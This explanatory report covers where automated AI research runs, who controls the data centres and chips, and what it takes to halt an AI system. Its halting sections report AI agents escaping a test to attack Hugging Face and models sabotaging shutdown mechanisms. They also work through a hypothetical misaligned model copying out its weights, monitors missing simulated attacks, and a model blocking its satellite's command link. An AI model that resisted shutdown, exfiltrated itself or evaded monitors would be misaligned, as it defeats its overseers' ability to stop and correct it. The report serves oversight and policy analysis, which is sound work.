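# Where automated AI research would physically run and who could halt it

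## What automated AI research is and what it needs to run

Automated AI research means AI systems doing AI research and development with little human labour. The systems propose ideas for better models, write the code to try them, run the experiments and train the next model. At the leading companies, people still share this work with AI systems, but the AI systems' part is growing. All of it happens on physical machines, in particular buildings, under some state's law, so someone can in principle stop it. Who can do so depends on where the research runs, and the amount of hardware it needs limits the possible places.

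A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, that can be stored and copied like any other file. Its developer is the company or state body that builds it and directs its use. During training, chips run huge amounts of data through the model and adjust the weights a little at each step. Inference is running the finished model, with the weights fixed, to compute a response to each input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can do this, even without the developer's consent. Developers also use their models for their own work, including research, and often these are models that the public cannot yet buy.

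A model is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Containment means keeping such a model from acting or copying itself beyond the machines its developer controls. Automated research makes containment harder because an AI system that does research needs access to chips and code, and perhaps to the weights of its own successor.

### How far automation has come

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks their progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the horizon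 doubled every four months in METR's original results, and that the new results, which add tasks that take people far longer, show some abilities still improving exponentially.

Research also takes judgement, and models did worse on the parts of the same tests that required it. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful attempts. It works well when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but badly when success is hard to define or takes a long time to become clear, as in choosing a research direction.

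Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published figures on its own research in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and where the computing capacity goes. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that the company distinguishes work on which AI "collaborates" from work that "AI leads", in which AI makes the more consequential decisions. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, according to a Korean developer forum's summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026). At OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, the list-price value of researchers' coding agent use has lately doubled about every month, according to *Data Insights* by Epoch AI, a research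 group that tracks the chips, money and data behind AI. Use is a poor measure of results, though. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, notes that where the rest of the job is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a fixed limit.

The best outside evidence on results is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks with internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, according to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The estimate of the pace is uncertain, because it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, and rests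 mostly on tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

Anthropic has told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI, a doubling of the pace. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets METR's findings as showing that the company has already crossed that threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. This evidence suggests that AI heavily assists AI research and automates part of it, but people still make most of the consequential choices.

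### Three workloads

Automated AI research uses chips for three kinds of work: inference for the AI researchers, experiments on small and medium models, and large training runs. These differ in how many chips must be close together, which matters more for location than the total number of chips.

In this report, an AI researcher is a running copy of a model with tools for writing and executing code. The model's weights have to fit into the chips' memory. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, needs 13 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, plus more memory for the working notes it keeps on each task. Those chips need very fast links to one another and can serve many AI researchers at once. Separate groups of chips hardly need to communicate, so a developer can spread this workload over many buildings.

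An experiment typically trains a model with some change and compares it with the same model without the change. It may take anywhere from one chip to several thousand. Training uses several times as much memory per weight as inference, because the chips also store pending adjustments to the weights. Chips working on the same experiment need a fast network between them, but different experiments can run at different sites. Together, the experiments can require a very large amount of computing, because each idea needs a test and most ideas fail.

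In a large training run, tens or hundreds of thousands of chips work on one model and exchange their adjustments at every step, so one slow link delays them all. Such runs favour a single huge campus more than any other workload does. The reinforcement learning part of training depends less on fast links because much of it is inference, in which the model makes many attempts and only the scored results are used to update the weights.

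The electricity needed for a given amount of computing capacity depends on the chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) measures capacity in H100-equivalents, comparing each chip's rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic with the H100's 1,979 trillion operations a second. An installed H100 draws about 1,450 watts of IT power, which covers the computing equipment but not cooling. Nvidia's newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts and has 2.53 times the capacity. One megawatt of IT power can therefore run about 690 H100s, or enough GB200s to provide about 1,210 H100-equivalents.

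### How many AI researchers one site could run

Take the campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic. Epoch AI has put it at roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts. (Its estimate for the end of 2025 was 470,000, which would cut the numbers of AI researchers below by a third.) The calculation needs five assumptions:

- The whole site does research and serves no customers.
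- Inference for the AI researchers takes 12% of the capacity, or 84,000 H100-equivalents. The figure comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, which reports that AI-driven work took about 12% of Anthropic's research computing in one week of July 2026. That may include experiments the models started, so it is only a rough guide.
- The model uses 200 billion weights for each token (a word or piece of a word), which costs about 400 billion operations.
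- The chips reach 5% of their on-paper speed, because in inference they spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. Each H100-equivalent then handles about 250 tokens a second.
- One AI researcher gets through 50 tokens a second, day and night.

The values for model size, chip efficiency and token use are guesses, because the leading developers keep the real figures secret. With these values, the site could run about 420,000 AI researchers, five for each H100-equivalent used to run them. The other roughly 616,000 H100-equivalents would be left for experiments and training, about one and a half for each AI researcher.

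The number of AI researchers per chip is the most uncertain quantity. A larger model, or one that uses far more tokens per idea, could lower it tenfold, and a small model with efficient software could raise it tenfold. The table shows results for a range of values, and for the case where inference takes half the site.

| AI researchers per H100-equivalent | AI researchers (inference 12%) | H100-equivalents left for each | AI researchers (inference 50%) | H100-equivalents left for each |
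|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42,000 | 15 | 175,000 | 2 |
| 5 | 420,000 | 1.5 | 1.75 million | 0.2 |
| 50 | 4.2 million | 0.15 | 17.5 million | 0.02 |

These are running copies, not the equals of as many human scientists, and METR's results on judgement suggest that many of them would try poor ideas. But even the lowest figure is tens of thousands of copies, and in most of the table each copy has almost no compute for experiments. A large training run would leave them even less. Training xAI's Grok 4, the largest run known to Epoch AI when it compiled its figures, took about 5×10^26 operations. At a fifth of their on-paper speed, the 616,000 H100-equivalents would need about 24 days to repeat that run and could run no other experiments in the meantime.

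By the same arithmetic, 10,000 AI researchers would need only 2,000 H100-equivalents and two or three megawatts, or ten times that on the pessimistic assumption. Many ordinary data centres could supply either amount. The researchers also need less hardware over time. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Whether software alone could drive progress

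If AI researchers need little compute and experiments need a lot, much depends on how far the researchers can get without more chips. One view is that better software could sustain progress by itself. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes how this loop would work with a fixed stock of chips. A more capable model supplies more research labour, which increases total research effort, which produces a still more capable model. If each round comes faster than the one before, progress speeds up without new chips. The opposing view is that the loop stalls where labour should increase research effort, because the extra researchers have to wait for the same chips.

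METR's finding supports the software side. The strictest bottleneck view holds that the scarcer input sets the pace, so a surge of AI labour without a matching surge of chips should have changed little. Davidson argues that a doubling of the pace rules that view out. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

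Older evidence suggests the same. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 improvements in training methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much computing it took to develop each one. It concludes that caps on computing alone would be unlikely to slow such innovation much. However, it also finds that the computing required for resource-intensive innovations doubles every year.

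The case for hardware starts from how much labour the doubling seems to have required. Cotra treats a model's capability as depending on training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If growth in training compute has not sped up, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for capability to grow twice as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, software progress scales with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. Because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, Cotra settles on about ten, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally report. Cotra offers this as a measure of how powerful AI assistance has become, but it also measures how much labour is wasted when experiments do not keep up.

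Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, presses the point with a similar model, in which

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (experiment computing)^0.45.

Ten times the labour on the same chips gives about 3.5 times the progress, while ten times as much of both gives ten times the progress. A company whose researchers have become more productive therefore has a strong reason to buy them more chips for experiments. When Tadepalli counts the growth in computing for experiments, AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration drops from METR's 80% to below half. METR was confident that faster growth in training computing did not explain the acceleration, but computing for experiments is a different quantity, and METR and Tadepalli disagree partly about how quickly it grew. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's total spending on computing is rising about fourfold a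 year, but the share that goes to experiments is unknown.

The doubling is also too small to show whether labour can always make up for missing chips. It fits Tadepalli's formula, in which enough extra labour always can, but it also fits a hard ceiling, under which labour can do so only up to a point. Davidson thinks a bottleneck that takes effect later was always the most plausible kind, and adds that some methods may prove useful only at training scales nobody has yet reached. The strict bottleneck view looks wrong, but the evidence falls well short of showing that research could advance rapidly with a fixed stock of chips.

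The number of places that could host the research depends on whether software alone is enough or experiments limit progress. If software were enough, a few thousand chips in an unremarkable building might do, and a stolen model could carry on the work almost anywhere. If experiments are the limit, rapid progress needs one of the few campuses on the scale of New Carlisle. Restricting computing for research, a policy Tadepalli's analysis favours, would be much more effective in the second case. Even then, the research could also run on chips that the developers don't currently use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used some 10 to 15% of operating AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

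## Building, controller and legal territory: three senses of where an AI runs

The location of an AI system can mean the building that holds its chips, the party that controls the machines and the model weights, or the state whose law binds that party. All three coincide for a company that runs its own model on its own chips in its home country. But most leading developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, and cloud companies own virtually all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

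### What each sense covers

A model runs on particular chips, and those chips are in a building with an address, a power connection and network cables. The same model can run in many buildings at once, and an unused copy of its weights can be stored on a disk in another. Anyone who wants to cut a cable or seize a server has to know which building it is in.

An AI often has several controllers. The company that runs the facility can lock the doors and turn off the cooling. The chip owner usually administers the machines and can close a customer's account. The developer decides what the model does, and whoever holds a copy of the weights can restart it on other chips. Epoch AI's database of AI data centres separates some of these roles. It uses "owner" for the company that owns the chips, which may neither own nor run the facility, and "users" for the AI developers that use the computing capacity.

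A single developer's model can run at different sites controlled by different companies. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models from their own data centres. Epoch AI points out that the developers may lack operational control over those machines and so may be unable to switch them to research.

Legal territory concerns people and companies, because law binds them and not models. A state's law covers a building on its soil whoever rents it, and generally still binds a company based there when it rents machines abroad. At OpenAI's planned Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates, for example, Emirati law governs the building and G42, the Emirati company that owns the chips, while American law still binds OpenAI as the user. The two states could give conflicting orders about the same machines.

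### The largest sites

Epoch AI ranks Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, as the largest known AI data centre. Its owner is SpaceXAI, the AI business of SpaceX and the successor to xAI. The table lists the five largest sites by IT power.

| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Chip owner | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor |
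| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | 818,000 | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | 1,019,000 | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Prometheus, Ohio | 676 | 770,000 | Meta | Meta |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 636 | 769,000 | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft |

Cursor makes an AI coding tool, and Oracle is a cloud provider. Prometheus is the only one of the five sites where a single company owns all the chips and is their only user. The five sites together have 4.4 gigawatts of IT power, more than a quarter of the 15.7 gigawatts at the 99 sites in the database.

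Older Epoch pages give a lower figure of 946 MW for Colossus 2. That was the estimate in August 2026 and still the estimate in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated on 6 November, which ranked New Carlisle first. The 1,246 MW figure dates from between that update and early December. Epoch had expected the site to reach 1,531 MW in early 2027, so a jump of that size is plausible. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* also shows New Carlisle's capacity rising by about a fifth on 19 October, from 686,000 to 818,000 H100-equivalents, which would raise the numbers of AI researchers calculated above for that campus by nearly as much.

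The order at the top is uncertain. Estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so Colossus 2 could plausibly have anywhere from 890 to 1,740 MW. The order also depends on whether sites are ranked by power or by computing capacity. New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but less computing capacity, because Amazon's own chips there do less work per watt than the newer Nvidia chips at Abilene.

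Any such list soon goes out of date. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for IT power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, faster than power because chips have improved. Colossus 1, also in Memphis, held the computing record from September 2024 until June 2025, but now has less than a fifth of the capacity of Colossus 2. The largest planned site that Epoch tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

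### The United States, China and the rest

Most of the sites in Epoch's database are in the United States, including 15 in Texas and 7 each in Ohio and Virginia. That partly reflects where the researchers looked first, so counting entries does not give national shares. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced a list of 13 sites, all American, and the group has since added foreign sites under a lower size threshold.

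Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* gives a rough split of computing capacity, based on an older Epoch list of chip clusters built through 2025. Among the 482 clusters with a confirmed location and known performance, the United States has 77.6% of the capacity, China 10.8%, and all other countries 11.6%. The list relied mainly on public disclosures and press reports, so it probably undercounts countries where companies disclose little, of which China may be the largest. The scenario project Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes a share of about 5% for Europe.

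Comparing single sites shows the gap between the two leading countries more directly. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents. Its computing capacity was 7% of Colossus 2's when Epoch compared them in early November, and is between 5% and 6% on the newer figure. Horinger also gets less than half as much computing capacity from each megawatt as Colossus 2 does, because it uses Huawei's Ascend chips.

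All these shares are based on where the buildings are. Shares by controller would look different, but too many owners and users are unknown to calculate them reliably. For example, DayOne Nusajaya in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, is one of the largest sites outside the United States, with an estimated 473 MW, but Epoch AI listed neither a chip owner nor a user for it in a June 2026 table.

### How researchers find the sites

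In September 2026, Epoch AI's explorer covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity, across 86 sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* put the estimate at 46% by 3 December, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. If the chips it leaves out are about as efficient as those it includes, the explorer omits about 18 gigawatts of IT power, with a range of about 4 to 37 gigawatts across that interval.

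Much of the missing capacity may be in sites under 100 MW, which are harder to find, and in older sites, which Epoch mostly leaves out. Small sites matter because, by the earlier calculation, 10,000 AI researchers might need only two or three megawatts.

The search usually starts with a company announcement, a news report, another database or a social media post. Epoch's researchers read, for instance, that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi. They looked through satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they matched Amazon's in Indiana.

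From above, an AI data centre differs from a warehouse by its rows of cooling units with large fans, its diesel backup generators and its electrical substation. The cooling equipment also gives an idea of the size, because the electricity that chips use turns into heat. The researchers count the units, estimate the capacity of each from such features as the number and diameter of its fans, and allow for heat from other equipment:

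IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead.

Researchers estimated 210.5 MW of cooling at a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, from its seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, almost exactly what a permit document indicated. The method can fail badly when researchers misidentify the equipment. At Fairwater Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of chips.

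Permits and company statements fill some of the gaps. American builders normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may include blueprints and the name of the facility's owner. SpaceX gave chip counts for Colossus 2 in a stock market filing. Without such disclosures, Epoch often infers the chip type from the owner, so a wrong guess about the owner can also distort the estimate of computing capacity.

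Satellite images help much less in identifying the controller. Cloud companies often keep secret which developer rents which site. When the database had 96 sites, Epoch named a chip owner for 86 and a user for 71, and marked each name as confident, likely or speculative.

Chinese sites need even more guesswork. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* cites blurred fan blades in satellite images, water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside as evidence that buildings were running. A local government notice helped to date another building's completion. Epoch names Huawei as the chip owner but gives no user. For a site in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, it changed the chip owner on 30 October from VNET, a data centre company, to the internet company ByteDance, and marked the new name as speculative. A week later it cut its estimate for Huawei's Wuhu site from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents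 because its researchers had revised their view of which chips were inside, although the estimated power hardly changed.

Who owns and uses some American sites is just as unclear. On the day of the Ulanqab change, Epoch named Meta, again speculatively, as both owner and user of a large campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa. Better images would not settle who owns or uses a site. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing capacity without something like a know-your-customer scheme, which requires sellers to establish who their customers are.

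### One site, several companies

Colossus 1 changed controller with little visible change to the site. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use the site's entire capacity, which Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts at 276,000 H100-equivalents and 340 MW, though SpaceXAI still owns the chips. A satellite image from 15 June showed no major change since February, only some new solar panels. Epoch assumes that Anthropic moved in by 1 June because the announcement promised access within the month. If the companies had kept the deal secret, outsiders would probably still think that SpaceXAI was using the site.

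SpaceXAI develops its own models, so Anthropic's model now runs on a competitor's machines. Anthropic decides what the model does, while SpaceXAI has physical access to the chips, whatever the contract allows it to do with them. *Anthropic to Tap Entire Colossus 1 AI Compute Cluster* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that Anthropic said the capacity would serve paying subscribers. That purpose is little evidence of whether research takes place in Memphis, and chips that serve customers there can free others for research elsewhere.

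SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor share one site at Colossus 2, so shutting down the whole building would stop all three companies' work there. The site and its power supply fall under two legal territories. The data centre is in Tennessee, but Cleanview reports that its on-site power is generated in Southaven, Mississippi, and that lines carry it to the data centre. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* suggests that the company may have put its gas turbines across the state border to get approval faster.

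Stargate Abilene divides the roles further. The site is on a campus of the energy company Lancium. Crusoe, an AI infrastructure company, built the data centre, and the two companies handle the power supply, according to heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* notes that Oracle owns the chips but does not operate the facility. OpenAI uses the chips. "Operator" is ambiguous at Abilene because one company can run the building while another runs the machines.

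The neighbouring plot also makes the address ambiguous. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, OpenAI had planned to expand there but changed its mind, and Microsoft then partnered with Crusoe on the adjacent 900 MW site. An instruction to Oracle would affect only OpenAI's chips, while one to Crusoe might affect Microsoft's too. Someone who wanted to stop a particular model at Abilene would have to know which company controls which machines.

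### Agents that act across borders

Suppose a model on chips in Indiana works as an agent, sending commands to a server in Malaysia. The model runs in Indiana, because the chips there compute each of its outputs. The server is a separate machine with its own building, controller and legal territory. Automated research could easily take this form, since AI researchers at one site can start experiments at another.

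Stopping either machine has only a limited effect on the other. If the server's owner disconnects it, the agent can carry on using other computers. If someone shuts down the chips in Indiana, the agent sends no more commands, but a training job it has already started in Malaysia can still finish. A full halt requires stopping the model and finding every program it has left running.

Legal authority is divided in the same way. Malaysia can apply its own law, including its computer crime law, to what happens on the server. But the model's chips are outside its territory, and the people responsible for the agent may be too. To stop the model itself, Malaysia would need help from the United States or the companies involved. If the agent copied the model's weights to a large enough cluster in Malaysia, the model would run there too, and shutting down the Indiana site would no longer stop it.

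### Data centres in orbit

In January 2026 SpaceX filed plans with the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates radio communications in the US, for an orbital AI data centre of a million satellites. Anthropic has expressed interest in working with SpaceX on several gigawatts of orbital computing capacity, according to Oladimeji.

Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction and control over it while it is in space. The satellite does not come under the law of each country it passes over, because the treaty forbids states to claim sovereignty over outer space. Article VI makes states responsible for what their companies do there and requires them to authorise and continually supervise those activities.

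Under the Registration Convention of the 1970s, only a launching state can register a satellite, so companies cannot pick any state they like. A launching state is one that launches the object, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. If several states qualify, they decide among themselves which one registers the satellite. The United States would normally register satellites that SpaceX launches from American soil for its own use. A foreign customer or launch site could make other states eligible. A developer that rented the satellite's chips would still be subject to the law of its home country.

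For a data centre in orbit, the controller matters more than the building, because nobody can walk in and unplug a satellite or cut off its sunlight. The simplest way to stop it is a radio command from its operator. The ground stations that send such commands are in some state's territory, and that state can order their staff to act. But if the operator loses its command link, or a misaligned model on board blocks it, seizing the ground stations would not turn off the chips.

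## What it takes to be able to halt an AI system

Halting power is the practical ability to stop a given AI activity in time and keep it stopped. A legal right to order the stop is only one part of that. Someone who knows which building an AI system runs in, who controls it and whose law applies may still be unable to stop it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the common reply to worries about dangerous AI, that someone can always turn the computers off, depends on people being able to identify the danger in time, trace it to parts they can reach, and stop those parts without causing something worse.

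### The conditions of halting power

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examines how law has handled the stopping of escalators, chemical plants, railways and AI systems. Perez asks what a stop can physically reach, who may order it, what evidence justifies it and whose knowledge counts. In practice, halting an AI system requires seven things, and each example below lacks only one of them.

- Knowledge that something is wrong, and of where it is running. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source. OpenAI controlled the agents but traced the attack to them only four days later.
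- Authority to act. A data centre technician notices that a tenant's model is attacking other companies and could cut its power within a minute, but the contract with the tenant forbids it.
- Physical or technical reach. The operator of an orbital data centre decides to turn off a satellite but has lost the radio link to it.
- Speed. In one of Perez's scenarios, an AI agent sells off an investor's portfolio faster than the investor can read the confirmations.
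- Completeness. An AI agent spreads a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The defenders can clean any machine they choose, but they miss one. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security researcher quoted in RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026), says they would have to interrupt every copy at the same time.
- The ability to prevent a restart. In 2013 a parked train carrying oil rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and killed 47 people. The railway had stopped the train but had not secured it.
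- Willingness to bear the cost. Pilots whose landing approach is unstable must climb away and try again, which costs time and fuel. They have the controls and the authority, but only about 3% of such approaches end that way, according to aviation research that Perez cites.

The ability to halt an AI system has to come from outside the model, because the model may not obey an instruction to stop. Perez describes experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which some 2025 models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. The tests were artificial, and on a more realistic benchmark the rate of shutdown resistance was about 16%. A model's output does nothing until an ordinary program carries it out, so whoever controls that program can close its accounts or cut its connection, whatever the model produces.

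Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, to see which conditions fail in practice. Two language models independently classified about 1,400 incidents, and AI was central to 1,213 of them. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of those (80%). Someone could have used an existing stop in 340 of these cases. In the other 632, a stop was possible but absent, because authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. But for highly autonomous systems, technology was usually what was missing (30 of 35 cases).

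These figures probably overstate how often stops fail, since people seldom report harms that a stop prevented. Perez also counted the spread of AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a gap in authority, a classification that a reader could dispute. Only six of the 30 autonomous cases involved software agents, and most of the others involved vehicles or robots, so they are weak evidence about automated AI researchers in a data centre.

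### Five things a halt might stop

A person can have full power to halt one activity but no power to halt another that uses the same model. The table lists five possible targets for a halt.

| Target | What the halt involves | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Ending its program and cancelling its passwords | Other agents, the model, and jobs the agent has already started |
| Public access to a model | Closing the model to customers | The developer's own use, including research |
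| A developer's internal use | Barring staff and AI researchers from the model | Customers' use, and research with other models |
| A whole site | Cutting off the machines or their power | Copies of the model at other sites |
| The ability to start again | Deleting weights, removing chips or dispersing staff | Copies already loaded into the memory of other chips |

An agent's model and its program often run on different companies' servers, so stopping one does not stop the other, as in the earlier example of Indiana and Malaysia. Perez lists six places to intervene: the model's output, the connections to tools, the program's server, the model's servers, the chips and the power supply. None of these interventions undoes messages already sent or records already changed. Some commercial products can intervene on a small scale; Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*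 describes one from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account.

For automated research, the difference between public access and internal use matters most, because a model that no customer can reach can still help design its successor. A halt to internal use may also be partial. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the highest risk level for cyberattacks in its safety framework. Perez reports that the company paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security rules and moved the model to isolated test environments, but development continued.

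*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) distinguishes restrictions on training from restrictions on inference. Limiting training does little about a dangerous model that already exists, so authorities have to control where and how it runs.

Shutting down a site can fail to halt an AI system because of features that engineers added for reliability. According to A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds*, a service that runs in several regions may send its traffic elsewhere when one data centre goes down, and backup systems may start automatically. Shutdown works much better on a workload concentrated at one site, such as a large training run.

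Removing the ability to restart a system is the most lasting kind of halt, but also the hardest to verify. Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026 under a government order and was able to restore them within three weeks because it still had the weights. Courts and regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete models. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, ordered Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete models built with face data collected without proper consent. Perez notes that outsiders cannot easily confirm such a deletion, so the order relied on the company's sworn statement. Even after a real deletion, a company still has the chips and the staff who know how to train a replacement.

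### Stopping time

Speed depends on four steps, and their total is the stopping time:

stopping time = detection + decision + delivery of the order + shutdown.

A stop comes in time only if the total delay, measured from the start of the dangerous activity, is shorter than the time the system needs to finish a harmful act or copy itself elsewhere.

Suppose a misaligned AI system doing research starts sending its own weights to a server outside the data centre. All the numbers here are invented. The model has a trillion weights at one byte each and the outgoing connection carries one gigabit a second, so the copy takes about 2 hours 13 minutes. Staff notice the traffic after six hours. Managers take 90 minutes to decide to halt the system, the order takes 20 minutes to reach the right engineer, and the machines stop five minutes later.

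| Step (invented minutes) | Starting case | Instant shutdown | Faster detection | Faster detection and decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 360 | 360 | 5 | 5 |
| Decision | 90 | 90 | 90 | 30 |
| Delivery | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Shutdown | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 475 | 470 | 120 | 60 |

In the starting case, the copy finishes more than five hours before the machines stop. Detection takes up three-quarters of the response time. An instant off switch would save only five minutes, so the copy would still finish first. Detecting the traffic within five minutes brings the total response time just under the time the copy takes, and the decision becomes the longest step. The last column assumes a rule like OpenAI's, under which, according to Axios, responders must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Slowing the connection to a tenth of its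 speed would also work, because the copy would then take about 22 hours, longer than even the slowest response in the table.

People can waste most of the time they have to stop a machine, even when the danger is visible and the switch is beside them. In February 2026 an escalator near Boston trapped a man by his clothing, and riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders about the buttons. Perez reports that when the same escalator trapped another person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

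The decision and delivery steps take longer when one company detects the danger and another controls the machines. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, a case for emergency controls by the campaign group ControlAI, warns that reaching the right people and persuading them could take hours, days or longer.

Detection can also fail altogether, and then there is no upper limit on how long it takes to stop an attack. Anthropic ran its monitors ten times on 40 simulated attacks. Half of the attacks went undetected in all ten runs, and only eight were caught every time, according to Axios.

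Some harmful acts are over before a person could decide to stop them. For accidents of this kind, Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the trading halts that stock exchanges impose when prices fall too fast. Against a system that deliberately undermines human control, Gruetzemacher prefers a planned series of increasingly strong measures, because such a system would adapt to each one. Those measures have to stay in place until the threat is gone, or the problem will start again.

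### Slowdowns, building bans and withheld releases

Several policies that sound like a halt do not stop systems that are already running. A slowdown, for example, makes each advance take longer, but the AI systems doing the research keep working. Discussing the leading developers' September 2026 call to pace AI development, Perez argues that someone may still need to stop a running system, whatever the pace.

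A ban on new data centres leaves the existing ones in use. Barnett and colleagues think a related measure, a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips, might delay dangerous AI by decades even without controls on existing chips. The delay would depend on how early the moratorium begins and how much software improvements can make up for a fixed stock of chips. A moratorium would not help anyone facing a dangerous model today.

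Refusing to release a model, like closing public access to it, does not by itself halt a model that is already running. Google DeepMind's safety framework provides for withholding a model from deployment if the risk is unacceptable, but Perez found no provision in it for halting one that is already running.

### The dispute over "kill switch"

Supporters of a kill switch see it as a last resort that companies could build now. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, gives as an example OpenAI's agents, which it describes as roaming the internet unchecked for four days. ControlAI wants both companies and governments to have switches, so that a regulator could stop several developers at once.

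Critics object that the phrase "kill switch" suggests a single button. Thierry Poibeau of France's national research centre told RTL Today that nobody controls AI as a whole, but whoever controls a system's machines and services can shut it down. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Eran Kahana, a legal scholar at Stanford, who prefers to call it "an ecosystem of actions" that stop, isolate or safely degrade a system.

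Much of this disagreement arises because people have different shutdown targets in mind. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that a local switch is probably "technically trivial", since someone can unplug a cable, but that a worldwide one is almost impossible. Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist in Canberra, similarly thinks an emergency shutdown is practical for a centralised system under one operator, but much harder once AI programs can act on other machines. Automated research on one developer's known machines is close to these easier cases, at least until a model copies itself or starts work elsewhere.

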